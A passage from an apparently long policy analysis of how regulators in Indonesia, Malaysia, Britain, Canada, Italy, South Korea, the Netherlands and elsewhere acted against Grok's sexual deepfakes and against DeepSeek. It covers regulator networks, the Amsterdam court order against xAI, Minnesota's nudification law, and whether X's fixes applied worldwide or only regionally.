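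Supporters of the view can reply that a binding order doesn't always change the product. Canada's findings, for example, didn't get the image generator suspended. X can also obey a foreign court by changing Grok only in that court's country. But the Irish privacy regulator's success in November is harder to dismiss. X suspended the use of some data for training after an objection, and no American authority is known to have asked for that change.

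The reply also applies to American law. The Take It Down Act became enforceable in May 2026. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, as Clubic reported. This shows that pressure at home had not solved the problem either, though it doesn't prove a violation, because the law requires removal only after a request.

### What the view predicts

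If this view is right, changes to a product should follow action by American authorities, app stores or investors more closely than action by foreign regulators. X's announcement on 14 January fits this, but the restriction of 8 January doesn't, unless the senators or the app stores had already pressed the company in private.

If this view is right, foreign cases should also slow down or narrow when Washington objects, especially where the same government handles both enforcement and trade. Companies should apply a foreign demand worldwide mainly when American authorities want the same thing or don't care, and use a geoblock when Washington objects. The view would be hard to defend if a company changed its product for Americans to satisfy a foreign regulator after Washington had told it not to.

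## Does one regulator's action cause the next?

The three views differ on how regulators affected each other in January 2026. If small states follow large ones, Ofcom's letter to X should have made a case in Malaysia or the Philippines more likely. If a small state can prompt others to act, Indonesia's block should have led to action by countries that would otherwise have waited. If the company and its home government decide what happens to the product, foreign regulators may well influence each other, but this matters little because their cases rarely change the product.

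A regulator can learn what its counterparts are doing from a newspaper or by asking them. Four networks exist partly so that regulators can ask each other.

### How the networks work

#### The Global Privacy Assembly

The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide association of data protection authorities, has had a permanent working group on enforcement since 2019. The group had 35 members and three observers, according to the Global Privacy Assembly (2023). According to the Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025), the authorities of Canada, Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong and Norway share the chair until December 2026, and Guernsey runs the secretariat.

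The group holds "closed enforcement sessions", in which members discuss a company or problem that concerns several of them. One session in 2022–23 covered ChatGPT. These sessions can lead to joint action, though slowly. After a session on data scraping (the automated copying of personal data from websites), twelve members signed a joint statement in August 2023. The group then met social media companies, and sixteen authorities signed a concluding statement in October 2024. This process produced guidance but no orders against anyone.

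Members share only non-confidential information in these sessions, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Enforcement cooperation repository / Enforcement cooperation resources*. They can share confidential information under a separate agreement, the Assembly's *Global Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation Arrangement* (2019). An authority that signs it can tell another about an investigation it is running or considering. The second authority must keep even the existence of that investigation confidential, and needs written consent before telling anyone else, including other authorities in its own country. The arrangement creates no legal obligations. A participant can refuse to help because it is short of staff or not interested, and the worst penalty for breaking the rules is exclusion.

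These terms make influence between regulators hard to detect. If a foreign colleague's confidential warning led an authority to open a case, the authority couldn't say so without permission. Its published reasons might look the same as if it had read about the problem in the press.

#### The Global Privacy Enforcement Network

The Global Privacy Enforcement Network began in 2010 in response to a recommendation by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *2025 global privacy sweep examined websites and apps used by children*, a notice from Guernsey's data protection authority (the ODPA), describes it as an informal network of more than 80 authorities. Its members include the FTC and California's attorney general, according to Inside Privacy, so the network includes a regulator in the home state of X and OpenAI.

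GPEN's most relevant tool is GPEN Alert, which the FTC and seven foreign authorities launched in 2015. Participating authorities, which must sign a memorandum, can use it to find out whether others are investigating the same company or practice. At launch, the system didn't carry detailed confidential material or consumer complaints, according to Wired-Gov's *Alert to help cross border privacy enforcement*. It mainly helped investigators find out whom to call. The Global Privacy Assembly now lists it as a platform for confidential information about investigations, so members may be able to share more than they could in 2015.

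The network also runs an annual "sweep", in which members examine the same kind of service together. In the 2025 sweep, 27 authorities reviewed nearly 900 websites and apps that children use. This is full coordination, and the participants announced it. But the network can't order a member to open a case or a company to change its product.

#### The Global Online Safety Regulators Network

Online safety regulators set up their own network in November 2022. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, chairs it in 2026. The regulator's page *Global Online Safety Regulators Network* lists nine members: authorities from Australia, Britain, Fiji, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovakia, South Africa and South Korea.

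The Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *Terms of Reference* (2024) requires members to have statutory independence from political and commercial interference. A government ministry, such as the one that blocked Grok in Indonesia, would struggle to meet that condition. Malaysia's communications regulator is an observer, so it can attend some meetings but cannot vote. It may have joined after the scandal, since the network planned to admit new observers in early 2026.

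Members can talk fairly freely, since their discussions are normally confidential only when someone shares sensitive information or asks for secrecy. The minutes are always confidential. The network isn't based on a treaty, so national law still determines what a regulator may pass on. It takes most decisions by consensus, and a member that breaks the rules can lose its vote and then its membership. It has no power over companies or over how members enforce their own laws.

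Informal sharing has been among the most valuable parts of the network's work, according to Ofcom's *Global Online Safety Regulators Network sets out priorities for next three years*. The network's *GOSRN Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that members held a session in 2025 on deepfakes and intimate images made without consent. So Ofcom and Australia's eSafety Commissioner belonged to a group that had discussed this kind of harm before the Grok scandal broke. That may have helped several regulators act quickly at the same time, without any of them reacting to another's case.

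#### The European Data Protection Board's taskforce

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the data protection authorities of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023, two weeks after Italy's order, and published its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* in May 2024. In February 2025 it widened the taskforce to cover AI enforcement in general.

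The EDPB has far stronger legal backing than the other three networks. The GDPR requires national authorities to cooperate on cross-border cases, and the EDPB can settle some of their disputes with a binding decision. Members of the taskforce exchange information and try to agree on an approach, but the taskforce cannot bind them, so each authority decides what to do.

### The joint statement of 61 authorities

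On 23 February 2026, 61 authorities published the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*, coordinated by the Global Privacy Assembly's enforcement working group. The signatories expressed concern about AI systems that make realistic pictures of identifiable people without their knowledge and consent, particularly image generators built into "widely accessible social media platforms". They named no company, but the description fits Grok closely.

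They asked organisations that develop or use such systems to do four things:

- build in strong safeguards against the misuse of personal information and the creation of intimate images without consent, especially of children
- be open about what the system can do, what uses they allow and what happens to people who misuse it
- give people an easy way to request the removal of harmful pictures, and respond quickly
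- provide extra protection for children, and clear information for them, their parents and their teachers

The statement includes no deadline or threat of a specific penalty. The signatories reminded companies that existing privacy law applies to these systems, so an authority that wants to punish a company still has to bring its own case under its own law. They committed themselves to little beyond an "aim to share information" about their approaches, as far as their laws allow.

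The group's co-chairs were more optimistic in Jahangir (2026), *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes*. They acknowledged that the law can restrict the sharing of personal data, but said authorities can discuss most compliance work "to some level". Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, pointed out in the same article that cooperation within the EU has a legal basis, while no legally binding international mechanism covers the 61 signatories. She still thought voluntary cooperation could work, even if it ended in separate cases.

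The title of Jahangir's article overstates the number of countries, since five of the signatories were from Canada, three were from Mexico and two were EU bodies. The British, Canadian and Irish regulators that were investigating Grok's use of personal data at the time all signed, as did the Philippine privacy commission. None of the signatories came from Indonesia or Malaysia, the first two countries to block Grok, or from India, Japan or the United States. The United States, where the company is based, has no federal data protection regulator.

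The statement also came too late to have started the spread of enforcement. By then, all three Asian blocks had ended, and the British, Canadian and Irish privacy regulators had opened their cases. The co-chairs cited the British and Canadian investigations as evidence of coordination. They could be right if the authorities had been talking privately in January.

The co-chairs did give one example of direct influence. Hong Kong's privacy regulator published advice on using AI chatbots safely, which helped inspire a joint advisory on AI-generated images from Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man. This is the clearest acknowledged case of one authority following another in the Grok affair. But both documents were guidance and involved no use of legal power against X or xAI, so they don't count as enforcement.

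Guernsey has only about 64,000 people, so its authority could never threaten X with a serious loss of revenue. As co-chair and secretariat, though, it can help put a subject on the agenda and organise a text that dozens of larger authorities sign. This gives the small-state view limited support, because a very small jurisdiction can influence what other regulators say publicly but can't make any of them open a case.

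### Telling copying from a common shock

Several regulators can act within days of each other because they copy one another, coordinate, or respond to the same event. The timing alone is very weak evidence of which explanation is right, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 50 regulators read the same exposé, and each has a 3 percent chance of acting on any given day. After five days, about 7 will have acted, even if they pay no attention to each other. If seeing one regulator act on the first day raises the others' chance to 4 percent a day, about 9 will have acted by then. But luck alone could easily move the total by two or three either way, so you couldn't detect the difference from a single scandal.

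More specific evidence can help.

- **Order of events.** An action can't cause something that happened before it, so dates can rule an explanation out. They rarely prove one, and they can mislead. A regulator may decide weeks before it announces anything, and a company may respond to a threat before anyone carries it out.
- **Shared wording.** Two regulators that make the same mistake, or use the same unusual legal argument, have probably been in contact or read each other's work. Ordinary similarities count for less, especially within the EU, where authorities apply the same law.
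- **Citations.** An official who mentions a foreign case clearly knows about it. But a minister may mention it to defend a decision already made, and confidentiality rules may prevent a regulator from mentioning one that did influence it.
- **Network membership.** If networks spread enforcement, members should act sooner than non-members with similar laws and similar numbers of users.
- **A comparison product.** The most useful comparison would be a product with the same fault and equally bad publicity, but which no regulator acted against early. If regulators eventually acted just as quickly and in similar numbers, the early action probably made little difference in the first case.

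### What caused X to restrict Grok

In explaining the restrictions to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, X said that it became aware of the problem on 28 December 2025 and started its crisis protocol that day. The Grok account posted an apology the same day for a sexualised picture of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. No official action against Grok over these pictures is known from before 2 January, so by X's account it started work without one.

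On 8 January xAI stopped the Grok account from making sexualised pictures of identifiable people and limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. Indonesia's block came two days later, and Malaysia's also came after these first limits, so neither block can have caused them unless X knew it was coming.

But authorities in France, India, Malaysia and Britain had all taken steps before 8 January. Any of these steps could have made X move faster or adopt stricter limits than it had planned. The response took more than ten days, which the commissioner thought was too slow for a crisis, and that left plenty of time for outside pressure to have an effect. The companies also had an interest in telling a regulator that they had acted promptly and on their own initiative.

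By the time xAI extended the measures to the other versions of Grok on 14 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its investigation and California had announced one. Any of these could have contributed, and the dates don't show which did. X might also have planned the extension from the start, since companies often introduce a change to one version of a product before the others. The graphic material that Wired had found on the app and website would have given X a reason to restrict them even if no country had blocked Grok.

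AI Forensics, whose figures the commissioner cites, found that more than half of the Grok images it sampled between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share was close to 10 percent. X announced the wider limits late on 14 January, so they probably explain little of the fall. The 8 January limits are a more likely cause, although the craze may also have been fading. The figures don't show whether the share fell before or after the two blocks.

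The order of events therefore weakens the claim that the small states' blocks made X start fixing Grok. The blocks may still have helped bring about the wider limits.

### Whether regulators followed each other over Grok

The best evidence of one country influencing another comes from Malaysia, whose minister cited Indonesia's block when defending his own. But Malaysia's regulator had begun pressing X a week before Indonesia acted. Malaysia would almost certainly have had a case against X anyway, though Indonesia's block probably made it easier for Malaysia to impose its own, or to do so sooner.

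Ofcom opened its investigation on the first working day after X's deadline to reply, so British procedure is enough to explain the date. Indonesia's block came on the weekend between the two. It may have added to the pressure on Ofcom, but Ofcom was already on course to decide at about that time.

The body of the Canadian commissioner's report doesn't refer to any other country's case against Grok. But his office co-chairs the enforcement working group, so it was well placed to hear from other regulators. It may have heard about their cases in confidence, in which case the report would still not mention them.

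The authorities also relied on different legal grounds. Indonesia's ministry applied rules on prohibited content, Ofcom asked whether X had assessed its risks, and Canada's commissioner examined whether the people in the pictures had consented. They therefore probably did not copy each other's legal reasoning. A regulator can still feel pressure to act after another country imposes a block, and then use whatever law it has.

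The networks don't seem to have triggered the early actions. They mainly serve regulators, and ministers or ministries took the first steps in France, India and Indonesia. Members such as Ofcom and the Irish privacy authority mostly opened slower, formal investigations. But ministries can often act faster than independent regulators, so the difference may have more to do with legal powers than with network membership.

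In May 2025, people were already using Grok to undress women in photographs, but no known enforcement followed for seven months. Regulators had no early block to copy, which fits the idea that a first action matters. But Grok also had no edit button then, and there was no worldwide scandal, so regulators had no common shock to react to either. A comparable scandal over a rival image generator, without an early block, would be much more informative.

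On balance, most of these authorities took an interest in Grok in response to the same shock. Indonesia's example probably affected when Malaysia acted, and perhaps when the Philippines did. This gives little support to either the large-regulator view or the small-state view, because both large and small states acted early, and most had their own reasons.

### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose chatbot attracted millions of users within days in January 2025. Regulators worried more about how it handled personal data, which it stored in China, than about the chatbot's answers. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority there could act against it, as with ChatGPT in 2023.

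#### Italy

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data on servers in China, according to the Garante's press release that day, *IA* (2025). DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that European law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores.

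The Garante rejected this and, in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The grounds included DeepSeek's English-only privacy policy, its storage of data in China and its lack of an EU representative. The Garante also opened an investigation.

DeepSeek withdrew the app after receiving only a list of questions, before the order that news reports often credit with removing it. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the website still worked for people who had registered earlier.

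#### South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek its own questions on 31 January, the day after Italy's order. It also tested the service and found that DeepSeek was sending user information to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while it fixed the problems, and DeepSeek agreed. New downloads stopped on the evening of 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

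The evidence that Italy's action led to South Korea's is weak. The Korean questions came immediately after DeepSeek launched its service there, which would have been a natural time to ask them anyway. One Korean official, Nam Seok, mentioned Italy at the press conference on 17 February, but only to contrast the two cases. He said the Italian authorities had suspended the service, whereas DeepSeek had accepted a recommendation in South Korea. The commission said its own analysis had confirmed shortcomings that Korean and foreign media had pointed out, which makes the press the common source. The ByteDance finding also went beyond anything in Italy's order.

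In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without consent, Reuters reported in *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent* (2025). The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April.

#### The European response

The EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on 11 February, shows how the network in Europe responded to DeepSeek. The chair asked members what they were doing about the company, and they discussed Italy's order. Other authorities were also looking into DeepSeek. The members made the ChatGPT taskforce their forum for coordinating on DeepSeek and decided to create a "quick response team" for urgent cases, on the condition that it would not limit any authority's power to act.

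So Italy's action reached the other authorities through an official channel and helped produce a new way of working. But the minutes don't show that it caused another authority to open a case. Several cases had already begun, according to an EDPB spokesperson in The Star's *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says* (2025). The minutes also mention complaints by the campaign group noyb about data transfers to China, so European authorities had reason to worry about Chinese companies even without Italy's order.

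On 27 June, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, took a different route by reporting the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA. DeepSeek had failed to act on her request to withdraw the app or meet the EU's conditions for sending data to China. Apple and Google had to assess the report but didn't have to remove the app. Kamp objected to the transfer of data to China, while the Garante had treated its storage there mainly as a security problem. These different objections, and the five months between the two actions, make it unlikely that she simply copied the Garante. She may still have benefited from what the authorities had learned from each other during those months.

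#### Bans on government devices

Taiwan, Australia and several South Korean ministries barred DeepSeek from official devices within about a week of Italy's order. Their main purpose was national security, and distrust of a Chinese app gave them a reason to act without Italy's privacy decision, even though the timing suggests a link. The bans applied only to the governments' own staff and equipment, so the public could still use DeepSeek.

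#### Where the measures stand

The measures have lasted very different lengths of time. The Korean suspension ended after ten weeks. Italy's order stays in force indefinitely unless the Garante or a court lifts it. Berlin's report left the decision on the app to Apple and Google.

DeepSeek's arrival was an even clearer common shock than the Grok scandal, because the same product reached many countries within days. Italy acted first among the privacy authorities discussed here, and the others clearly noticed. The evidence that Italy's action changed what they did is strongest for how they organised themselves and weak for the cases they opened.

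### The records that would settle it

For X, the most useful records would be internal messages from 28 December to 14 January that show who ordered each restriction and what reason they gave. If staff were already preparing the wider limits on 9 January, the blocks can't have prompted them. The lawsuits in the United States could uncover such messages, since American courts can require a company to hand over internal documents.

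The dates of the regulators' internal decisions and their contacts with each other in early January would matter more than the dates of their announcements. Those contacts could include entries in GPEN Alert and calls between Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur. Much of this may stay secret. The EDPB, for example, removes passages from its published minutes to protect investigations.

Even complete files on Grok and DeepSeek would cover only two products. To measure how often one regulator's action leads to another's, researchers would need a list of many AI products with similar faults, including products that no authority acted against, and the dates of the first press reports and every official step. The most informative cases would be those in which the first regulator was delayed for a reason unrelated to the product, such as a vacant post or a public holiday. If the other regulators were also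 late, they had probably been waiting for the first one to act.

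## Does the company's fix reach every country?

The regulators who acted against Grok in January 2026 may have had little effect on each other, but if X answered one of them by changing Grok for everybody, that regulator also protected people in the other countries. X said that part of its response applied to everybody. This is hard to check because the company has described the change differently to the public, a Canadian regulator and a Dutch court, and most of the published tests come from the United States and Western Europe.

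### What a fix can look like

| Fix | Example | Who benefits outside the acting state |
|---|---|---|
| Change for all users | The Grok account stops undressing people in photographs | Everyone, including people whose governments did nothing |
| Geoblock | Grok refuses bikini pictures of real people only where they are illegal | People in the other countries on the list |
| Paywall | Only subscribers can make images through the Grok account | Everyone, as far as it reduces use |
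| Delayed launch | Meta kept its AI assistant out of the EU until March 2025 | Nobody directly |
| Withdrawal | DeepSeek took its app out of Italian app stores | Nobody directly |

A geoblock on AI undressing only partly protects even the residents of the country that asked for it, because it restricts users by location, while the person harmed is the one in the photograph. A geoblock on online gambling protects a country's own gamblers because they are the users. But if Britain gets a geoblock on undressing, a man in a country without one can still use the tool on a photograph of a woman in London and post the result where her friends will see it.

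X's paywall of 8 January, which covered the Grok account in every country, is harder to judge. The companies later argued in court that it had ended anonymous image-making on the account. It probably also reduced the number of images, since most people don't subscribe. But subscribers could still make them, and critics said X was charging for the abuse. xAI has since put similar limits on its separate app and website. It told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that free users could no longer make pictures or videos in the Imagine section, and could make only a limited number in the chat section.

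### How X split its January fix

On 14 January, X announced a worldwide restriction that stopped the Grok account from undressing people in photographs. It also announced a geoblock that stopped both the account and the chatbot inside X from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where the law forbade them. X kept the paywall, so only subscribers could use the account to create or edit images.

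Editing starts from a photograph, so anyone can be a victim. A model can generate a real person from words alone only if it has learned what that person looks like, and most such people are famous. The worldwide restriction on editing therefore covered the abuse that private women had suffered most, while the geoblock on generation probably mattered more to celebrities.

The worldwide part of the public announcement covered only the Grok account, but the "Edit image" button that had started the craze sent users to Grok's own website. xAI later claimed to the Canadian commissioner that the same measures had covered every version of Grok from the day of the announcement, but it had not said so publicly in that announcement.

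X had good commercial reasons to split the fix. The account's replies were public, so they caused the most visible harm and supplied most of the evidence against the company. Digitally undressing a stranger without her consent was also already illegal, or soon would be, in many of X's important markets, including much of the United States, so X had little to gain from allowing it anywhere. But a picture of a real person in a swimsuit is lawful in many places, and some subscribers pay for Grok because it allows more than its rivals do. Refusing such pictures everywhere would have cost X some of that revenue and might have led American officials to accuse it of applying foreign rules to Americans. This fits the case in the earlier Brussels effect comparison where a feature earns more elsewhere than a second version costs.

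Countries without a clear law fared badly under the company's fix. The announcement named no countries, so X decided where the pictures were illegal. That was often uncertain, because countries such as Britain and Canada were still changing their laws on such pictures. A government with broad rules on obscene content, such as Indonesia's, could easily tell X that the pictures were unlawful. A government would have had a weaker case if its only relevant law was a narrow offence that required proof of intent to cause distress. People in such a country were assured only of the worldwide restriction on the account.

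### What testers found afterwards

Journalists began checking the fix at once. On 16 January The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. It had then posted the videos on X, where anyone with an account could watch them within seconds. The Verge reported that week that Grok was still undressing people.

Reuters ran the most systematic of these tests and published it on 3 February. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67 percent) on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Reuters also found that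 the public Grok account had largely stopped producing such pictures while the chatbot had not. This fits the narrow wording of the announcement better than it fits what xAI told Canada.

On 9 March the Dutch abuse centre Offlimits uploaded one photograph of a real man to Grok and got back a video that put him in a sexual context. Grok did not check whether he had agreed. Offlimits wrote that this was easy with both free and paid accounts. X's lawyers replied that their clients had repeated the requests and that the Grok chatbot inside X had refused them. Both accounts may be true, because Grok's versions had different safeguards and a chatbot can answer the same request differently on different days.

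In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website. Users may have made some of them long before, so the finding doesn't show how often Grok was complying with new requests by then.

These tests show that the safeguards were unreliable in countries where regulators were investigating X. None of them compared two countries on the same day, so they can't show whether someone in Peru or Kenya had less protection than someone in Britain, or the same poor protection.

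### The company's own figure

In March, X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner did not accept this as proof that the measures were enough. People could still make sexual deepfakes with Grok and share them on X, and X had not explained what baseline it used for that figure. xAI gave no figures on whether its measures had worked on the separate app and website, saying it had no reliable way to count harmful images there.

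The missing total matters. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, or about 270,000 a day, and half of that would still be over 130,000. X was probably counting a much smaller set, perhaps only the images its own staff or software had judged to break its rules.

X's own figure makes the fix look less effective than one from AI Forensics, which found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen by at least four-fifths by mid-January. The two figures measure different things. AI Forensics counts pictures of invented people in bikinis, which may break no rule, and X may have counted violations more strictly after it tightened its rules in January. X also didn't break its figure down by country, so even if the figure were reliable, it wouldn't show where the fix applied.

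### The Amsterdam order

The Dutch case could have extended the fix furthest. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly for the harm being done. It didn't have to wait for Ireland to act, because the GDPR lets people sue in the courts of the country where they live. Offlimits sued xAI, X Corp. and X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that runs X in Europe. It asked for a ban but no damages.

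The companies told the judge that they shared Offlimits's aims, but the two sides disagreed about whether the companies' safeguards worked. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the companies' lawyers wrote on 6 March that strict safeguards against pictures of real people in revealing clothing had applied "globally, including in the Netherlands" since at least 20 January. They "categorically" denied that Grok allowed intimate images without consent. Offlimits made its video on 9 March, the same day the lawyers sent another letter asking how it had got round the restrictions.

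The judge found other weaknesses in the defence. The companies argued both that Grok could not produce child abuse material and that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance. They had not tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because such requests are illegal. Their description of the safeguards apparently left out the standalone app. They also argued that the user makes the picture and Grok is only a tool, but the judge held that xAI is the right party to prevent unlawful images because it controls what Grok can do.

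On 26 March the judge issued these orders:

- xAI may not generate or distribute sexual images with a function that undresses people without their explicit consent, "insofar as this concerns persons resident in the Netherlands".
- xAI may not make, distribute, offer, display or possess images in the Netherlands that count as child pornography under Dutch law.
- X Corp. may not offer Grok on X while xAI is breaking the ban on undressing. The Irish company may not offer it while xAI is breaking either ban.
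- All three companies must confirm to Offlimits in writing that they have complied.

A company that disobeys owes Offlimits €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million. The three companies together could owe at most €30 million.

#### Why a Dutch ban might bind everywhere

The ban on child pornography depends on where the conduct happens, while the ban on undressing depends on where the person in the picture lives. The judge explained the difference when limiting the order against X Corp., which does not offer X in the Netherlands. If an undressed picture of a Dutch resident spreads abroad on X, the harm still occurs in the Netherlands. An invented child has no country of residence, so a Dutch court has no authority over such images outside the country.

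On that reasoning, xAI is in breach if a user in São Paulo uses Grok to undress a woman from Utrecht in a photograph. Blocking the feature for users in the Netherlands would not prevent this. xAI would have to know which people in the photographs live there, but Offlimits' *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) states that the companies record nothing about the people Grok undresses, including where they live. If xAI can't identify residents of the Netherlands, its only safe course is to disable the feature worldwide.

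Offlimits (2026) declared the day after the judgment that Grok could no longer offer the function "anywhere in the world". Its lawyer, Karlijn Han, told Jahangir the same thing.

Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), the official Dutch text of the ruling, opens with a summary that limits the ban to images of people who live in the Netherlands and to making and distributing images there. The judge did not order a worldwide ban or discuss whether Grok checks where people live. Offlimits had asked for a ban on undressing people without consent, "in any event" where they were Dutch residents, which left room for a wider ban. The judge dropped "in any event" and dismissed whatever went beyond the orders. Offlimits had also assured the court that its claims concerned only the Netherlands, to show that a Dutch judge could hear them.

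Others described the ruling more narrowly than Offlimits did. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026), a summary by a legal scholar at Maastricht University, treats it as protecting Dutch residents. *Dutch ban Elon Musk's Grok undressing app over abusive images* (DutchNews, 2026) and Cyprus Mail (2026) reported a ban on using Grok this way in the Netherlands. These news reports are too narrow if they mean that the user has to be in the Netherlands, because the judge put no such limit on the undressing ban.

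Offlimits seems to be right about the practical effect but wrong to attribute it to the court. xAI has few other ways to comply. X knows which country an account belongs to, so it could protect photographs posted by Dutch accounts, but that wouldn't help when somebody uploads a saved picture to the Grok app. Recognising Dutch faces would require a database of them, which would raise serious privacy problems. Asking for proof of consent would be slow and easy to cheat. The order is so demanding because it protects so many people. The British MP Jess Asato, whose claim Stanciuc reported, wants Grok to stop making sexualised images of her, and xAI could in principle meet that demand with a filter for one face, but it can't do that for 18 million people.

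The penalty may be too small to force a change the company doesn't want. The €30 million maximum is about 1 percent of the 2025 revenue of the SpaceX segment that contains X and Grok. If undressing or the looser features around it earned more than €30 million, paying the penalty would be cheaper than complying, at least until Offlimits went back to court for a higher one.

As of early December 2026, no appeal, written confirmation or payment had been made public. Offlimits had asked for the confirmation within ten working days, and Jahangir reported that deadline, but the judge's order does not set one. The companies may have complied quietly, or nobody may have tried to collect payment.

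### Minnesota gets its own Grok

Events in Minnesota make full worldwide compliance less likely. The state enacted a ban on AI nudification on 7 May 2026, with 197 legislators in favour and one against (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law was due to take effect. It accepted that a state could ban the distribution of fake nudes made without consent. But according to Fortune (2026), it objected that this law also covered lawful images, including ones the person had agreed to, and threatened penalties of $500,000 per violation even for companies that tried in good faith to prevent violations. The state's lawyers replied that legislatures are "not powerless" to stop the tools that let fake nudes spread (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition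 to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*).

While the case went on, xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and placed special restrictions on their use of Grok Imagine, its image generator. According to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, the company reported that its moderation of image-editing requests from the state had risen by more than 10 percent.

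That is a small change for a law that bans an entire capability. If Grok had been stopping 100 of every 1,000 editing requests from Minnesota, it would now stop a little over 110. The worldwide filter was apparently already catching most of what the Minnesota filter catches. Grok may still grant the extra requests in other states, such as Illinois. Those requests don't necessarily involve unwilling victims, since the Minnesota law isn't limited to images made without consent. But xAI still had more to block in Minnesota five months after it told a Dutch court that its safeguards were global, so "global" seems to have meant a worldwide minimum, with stricter filters in some places.

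In September, a federal judge let Minnesota enforce its law against nudification apps (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). On 2 October, an appeals court temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). It is not publicly known whether xAI then gave Minnesotans back the ordinary version of its product.

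Minnesota has fewer than six million people, so a separate version of Grok must be fairly cheap to run. The case also fits poorly with the view that authorities in the company's home country decide what users everywhere get. When this American state threatened the company with heavy fines under a law passed almost unanimously, the company responded with a geoblock there and a lawsuit.

### Two older fixes that stayed regional

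A company's fix in one country may not apply in others, as disputes over training data in 2024 show. In June, Meta was about to start training AI on the public posts of adults who used Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to wait, and on 14 June Meta agreed to pause. Meta did not pause in the United States, and the European pause didn't cover Brazil. Brazil's data protection authority issued its own order on 2 July, with a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Meta then switched off some of its AI features in Brazil, promised users clearer notices and an easier way to object, and got permission to resume at the end of August. It didn't begin training on Europeans' posts until late May 2025, days after a German court refused to stop it.

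X made a similar concession. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts. X agreed to suspend its use of public posts collected between 7 May and 1 August from users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, and in September it made the undertaking permanent. The undertaking covered only that region and period, and in April 2025 the regulator opened a broader inquiry into how X had used Europeans' posts to train Grok.

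Both companies could keep these fixes regional because every post belongs to an account, and the company knows roughly where the account holder lives. It can remove Europeans' posts from a training set by sorting records. OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT in 2023 spread somewhat further, but its objection form was also available only in Europe. The Grok images are different because the person who needs protection often has no account with the company.

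### When a fix travels

A fix is therefore more likely to reach everyone when the company can't separate the people a law protects from everybody else. When it can do so easily, it usually limits the fix to the people protected. A fix is also more likely to reach everyone if the feature earns little and if American authorities object to it too, as they did to the undressing of strangers in images.

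This gives a small state an option that doesn't depend on the size of its market. If its law restricts what users within its borders may do, the company can comply with a geoblock. If the law protects the state's residents wherever someone makes the picture, the company may have to change the product worldwide. The Dutch order is the best example so far. The weakness of this approach is that the broader wording has no practical effect if the state can't make the company pay.

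A fairly simple test could show how far the January fix reached. On the same day, volunteers would submit the same requests with the same photographs of consenting people from perhaps ten countries, including some that have no specific law. They would try all three versions of Grok with free and paid accounts. They would need about 200 requests per country for each version to tell a refusal rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent. Some of the photographs should show Dutch residents, and most of the requests involving them should come from outside the Netherlands, to test whether the company has complied with the Amsterdam order or only blocked requests made from within the country.

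X could answer much of this by publishing which countries it geoblocks, the date it added each one, and its monthly refusals and violations by country. The independent audit that X and xAI promised Canada is supposed to include statistics on how well the safeguards work, though not necessarily for each country. Dated figures would also help show what caused any improvement. If refusals rose everywhere in the weeks after 26 March, the Amsterdam order would be a likely cause. If they rose only in the Netherlands, xAI probably chose to protect Dutch users and accept the risk that people elsewhere would go on undressing Dutch women in images.

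## Do regulators rely on findings made abroad?

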